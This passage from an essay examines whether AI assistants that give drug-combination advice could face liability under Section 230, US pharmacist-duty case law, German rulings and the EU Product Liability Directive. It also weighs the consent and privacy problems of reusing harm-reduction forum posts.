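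Jess Miers, a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argues that Section 230 should cover generative AI because the output depends on what users ask for. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that she also expects this to be hard to prove in court. Her argument is stronger when a user tricks a chatbot into writing a libel than when a user asks "Can I take these together?", because the false reassurance then comes from the assistant. The law's original sponsors have said they did not intend it to cover generative AI. A Senate bill would have denied AI companies immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting, according to Fortune (2025).

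### Garcia and the cases since

Most people who sue chatbot companies try to avoid Section 230 by challenging the chatbot's design. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot and then killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

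Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after the ruling. That is fair, because the judge only had to decide whether the claims could go forward. In July 2025 the court refused to allow an early appeal, according to George Mason University (2026), and the parties later settled. As a result, no higher court reviewed the ruling and no jury heard the evidence.

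The distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to drug advice. Suppose an assistant says that two sedatives are low-risk together, and a user who relies on this is injured. The developer would say the advice was a mistaken idea, like an error in a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who had relied on its mushroom guide and eaten poisonous mushrooms. The injured user would say the design was at fault, because the developer built an assistant that could reassure people about sedatives and left out a simple block on such answers. The design argument seems stronger when the assistant recommends an amount, because developers can decide in advance whether it should ever do that.

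OpenAI may also argue that product law doesn't apply. The National Law Review reports that the company calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, and product liability traditionally covers products, not services. If a court agreed, plaintiffs would have to rely more on negligence, which requires showing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging harms that include dangerous medical advice. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. This avoids some of the difficulty over Section 230, because the company made those claims itself. Tech Justice Law, an organisation involved in the suit over Sam Nelson's death, filed four more private cases the same day. A California court is already handling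 many of the organisation's earlier cases together.

None of this has produced a decision on drug advice. A federal court refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause a case about a murder and suicide, but that dispute concerned a related state case (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In a case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI would find that defence harder to use against someone who had just told ChatGPT which sedative they had swallowed.

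### The duties of a pharmacist

Lawyers who compare assistants with pharmacists think that courts already have suitable rules. They rely on three state court decisions in particular.

In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (Illinois, 2002), a pharmacy's computer had a record of Heidi Happel's allergy to a group of painkillers. When she brought in a prescription for one of them, the pharmacist overrode the computer's alert and told neither her nor her doctor. She had an allergic reaction. The court held that a pharmacy with such information has a narrow duty to warn, partly because a phone call takes so little effort. By the same reasoning, an assistant that knows someone has taken one sedative should warn them about taking a second, and doesn't need to investigate their medical history first.

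In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (Indiana, 1994), a customer used up a dangerous prescription drug much faster than the doctor had directed, and the court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling the prescription when that happens. An assistant that remembers months of conversations could notice a similar pattern.

In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (Massachusetts, 2002), the pharmacy gave a customer a short list of warnings about the antidepressant trazodone but left out a significant side effect. The court held that a pharmacy that chooses to give drug information must make it complete and accurate, and the verdict was $357,000. People who compare AI assistants to pharmacies see the same fault in a reply that gives a warning and then a dose.

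But a pharmacist has a licence, hands over a labelled product and can often look up the patient's other medicines. An assistant doesn't know what is in the pill or who is asking. This matters least for the duty to warn in *Happel*, because a warning needs little certainty. If someone says they took Xanax and the pill was a counterfeit containing an opioid, "don't add another sedative" is still the right advice. To reassure someone, the assistant would need the knowledge it lacks.

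*Hooks* applies less well to AI assistants, because a pharmacist who refuses a refill reduces the supply of the drug, while an assistant that stops answering leaves the person with the same pills and less advice. The assistant would also have to keep records to notice a pattern, and that may frighten people away. Supporters reply that the duty would cover only conversations the assistant already remembers. This limits the surveillance, but it also gives developers a reason to build assistants that remember less.

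*Cottam* is the hardest to apply, because no one can give complete information about an unidentified pill, and a drowsy reader won't finish a list of every known risk. A workable version of the rule would require the assistant to mention any danger that could soon kill the person and to state plainly what information it lacks.

These duties would apply differently to an assistant that only links to a source:

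| Case | If the assistant writes the answer | If it only links |
|---|---|---|
| *Happel* | Warn about the drugs the person has named | Put the warning in the text beside the link, since few people open links |
| *Hooks* | Mention that the person is taking more, or taking it more often, and suggest help | Stop sending the same drug page each time and link to a treatment service |
| *Cottam* | Include every danger that could soon kill, and say what is unknown | Choose a page that covers the combination, and never quote a risk grade without its conditions |

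An assistant that gave only a link would have the best defence under *Cottam*, because it offered hardly any information of its own. It would have the weakest defence under *Happel*, because it had information about the first sedative and didn't mention the danger. A developer therefore can't rely on linking to escape responsibility, at least if courts accept the comparison with pharmacists.

Courts in other states don't have to follow these three decisions and may not accept this argument. A court can judge a licensed pharmacist against what a competent pharmacist would have done. But as the Petrie-Flom Center essay points out, malpractice standards don't apply to software, and no court has yet described how a reasonable AI system would behave. Chatbots also can't claim the legal immunities that lawmakers created for poison centres and needle exchange workers. Referring someone to a poison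 centre therefore passes the difficult judgement to people whose role the law already recognises. The developer would probably still be responsible for a wrong phone number or a mistake in the first safety steps.

### Germany and the European Union

German courts have been more willing to hold a company responsible for what its AI writes. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own statements and ordered the company to stop repeating false claims in them about two publishing companies. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that a German search engine is normally liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation.

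PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons. Google's summaries used their own words and structure, and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because the linked sites had never made the claims. The same gap in liability could arise if an assistant combined two accurate pages about separate sedatives into a false statement that the drugs were safe together, since neither site would have made a mistake.

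Google argued that people know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court answered that a reader may take a self-contained answer at face value. A year earlier, in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court took nearly the opposite view. It found that no reasonable reader would take ChatGPT's output as fact, given its disclaimers. Developers who have since dropped medical disclaimers may have weakened that defence.

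The Munich order is preliminary, and Google can appeal. It also protects people whom an AI system describes falsely, not readers who act on its advice. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) argues that the order's reasoning applies to anything that rewrites sources into new statements, including health answers. This is a persuasive argument for treating those answers as the company's own statements, but an injured reader would still have to show that the company owed them a duty and that the advice caused the harm.

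An appeal court in Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot falsely gave its two directors specialist titles (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). The decision isn't final, but if it stands, a German drug service that put a chatbot on its website might be liable for the chatbot's claims, even if another company built the model.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a more direct claim because it treats software, including AI, as a product. They have to show that the product was defective and caused harm, but they don't have to prove negligence. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) confirms that the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives a chatbot that induces someone to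 harm themselves as an example of what the directive could cover.

However, the directive also states that information is not a product. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) had reached the same result under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper column on horseradish poultices gave wrong advice that injured a reader who followed it, but the court held that the article was not a defective product. A bad page on a drug site is much like that column. Courts will have to decide whether an assistant's answer is also information or is the behaviour of defective software. This may again favour linking, since the dangerous text would be on someone else's page.

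European law may be stricter than American law about selecting posts. In June 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU (2026) held that a service loses its protection as a host if its algorithm decides how and in what order it rebroadcasts users' information. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* gives the ruling a narrow reading, under which basic indexing and recommendation remain protected. An assistant that picks three posts out of thousands to answer one person's question seems closer to controlling the information than to indexing it.

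The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability but formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). A year later, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Consent and payment

Someone who describes a bad drug experience on Bluelight is usually writing for other members, who know the forum's slang and can ask what happened next. Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano argue that people seeking support from peers haven't agreed to supply a commercial AI system, even if their posts are public. They object to taking this knowledge "without consent, context or reciprocity".

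A company can have legal permission to use posts without the consent of the people who wrote them. In 2024 Reddit agreed to supply its users' posts to Google and OpenAI, which its terms allow. Someone who wrote about withdrawal in 2015 may not have expected this, and the deals paid Reddit, not the volunteers who write and moderate the drug subreddits.

Curated sites are simpler because a developer can ask one organisation for permission. PsychonautWiki publishes under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse its text if they credit the site and share adaptations on the same terms. Erowid's experience reports have carried a notice forbidding people to feed them into AI systems without written permission. Many others have copied TripSit's chart, but that doesn't mean TripSit allows companies to use it, so a developer should check the current terms or ask. Drugbot's makers got permission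 for the pages they copied, so a small team can do this.

Harm reduction groups lose money when a company takes their work without asking, and Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano warn that this can also damage trust and make good resources harder to sustain. Crediting the groups is an easy remedy that also helps readers. Companies could also pay for access, report errors their users find and pass on questions that the groups' sites don't yet answer.

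### Exposing the people who post

Crediting contributors by name or pseudonym can harm those who have described an illegal act. A forum member may use the same pseudonym for years and mention a city in one post, a job in another and a pregnancy in a third. Each post reveals little, but software can combine them, as Powell and colleagues did to study side effects. An employer, a former partner or the police could use the same method to identify the member.

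Reuse adds to the risk because it can bring a post to people who would never have opened the forum and can preserve words that the writer has since deleted. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has examined whether developers have a lawful basis for scraping personal data and how people can exercise their rights over it. Writers will find it hard to use those rights if they don't know that a company has a copy of their posts.

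This conflicts with the best protection against invented citations, which is to quote the source word for word. Anyone can paste an exact quotation into a search engine and find the account that wrote it. An assistant should therefore quote curated sites exactly but paraphrase individual posts, leave out usernames and personal details, and credit the forum as a whole. Readers would find the paraphrase harder to check, but that seems acceptable for a warning.

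### The case for wide reuse

Some contributors would probably be glad that AI assistants copy their warnings. Harm reduction sites exist to get safety information to people who use drugs, and many of those people will never visit one. Someone who wrote "never mix these, my friend died" presumably wanted strangers to read it. An assistant that repeats the warning to a student who has never heard of Bluelight does what the writer hoped for, even if the forum loses a visitor.

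Asking every contributor for permission would also be impossible, because many old accounts are abandoned and some of their owners have died, perhaps from the drugs they wrote about. A strict consent rule would remove their warnings first, while sellers would readily consent to the reuse of their advertising.

This is a good argument for repeating warnings, but it doesn't justify everything a company might do with the posts. A person who wants a warning to spread may still object if a company uses their account of addiction to train a paid product or target advertisements. A site's purpose is also not enough to justify a use of its members' posts, because the managers who set that purpose don't bear the risk of exposure.

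A developer could reasonably ask the site for permission instead of asking each writer, honour deletions, and let members opt out. It could take facts about danger from posts and leave out the life stories. For the sedative question, this would take almost nothing away from the answer, since the assistant can warn about slowed breathing without using anyone's story.
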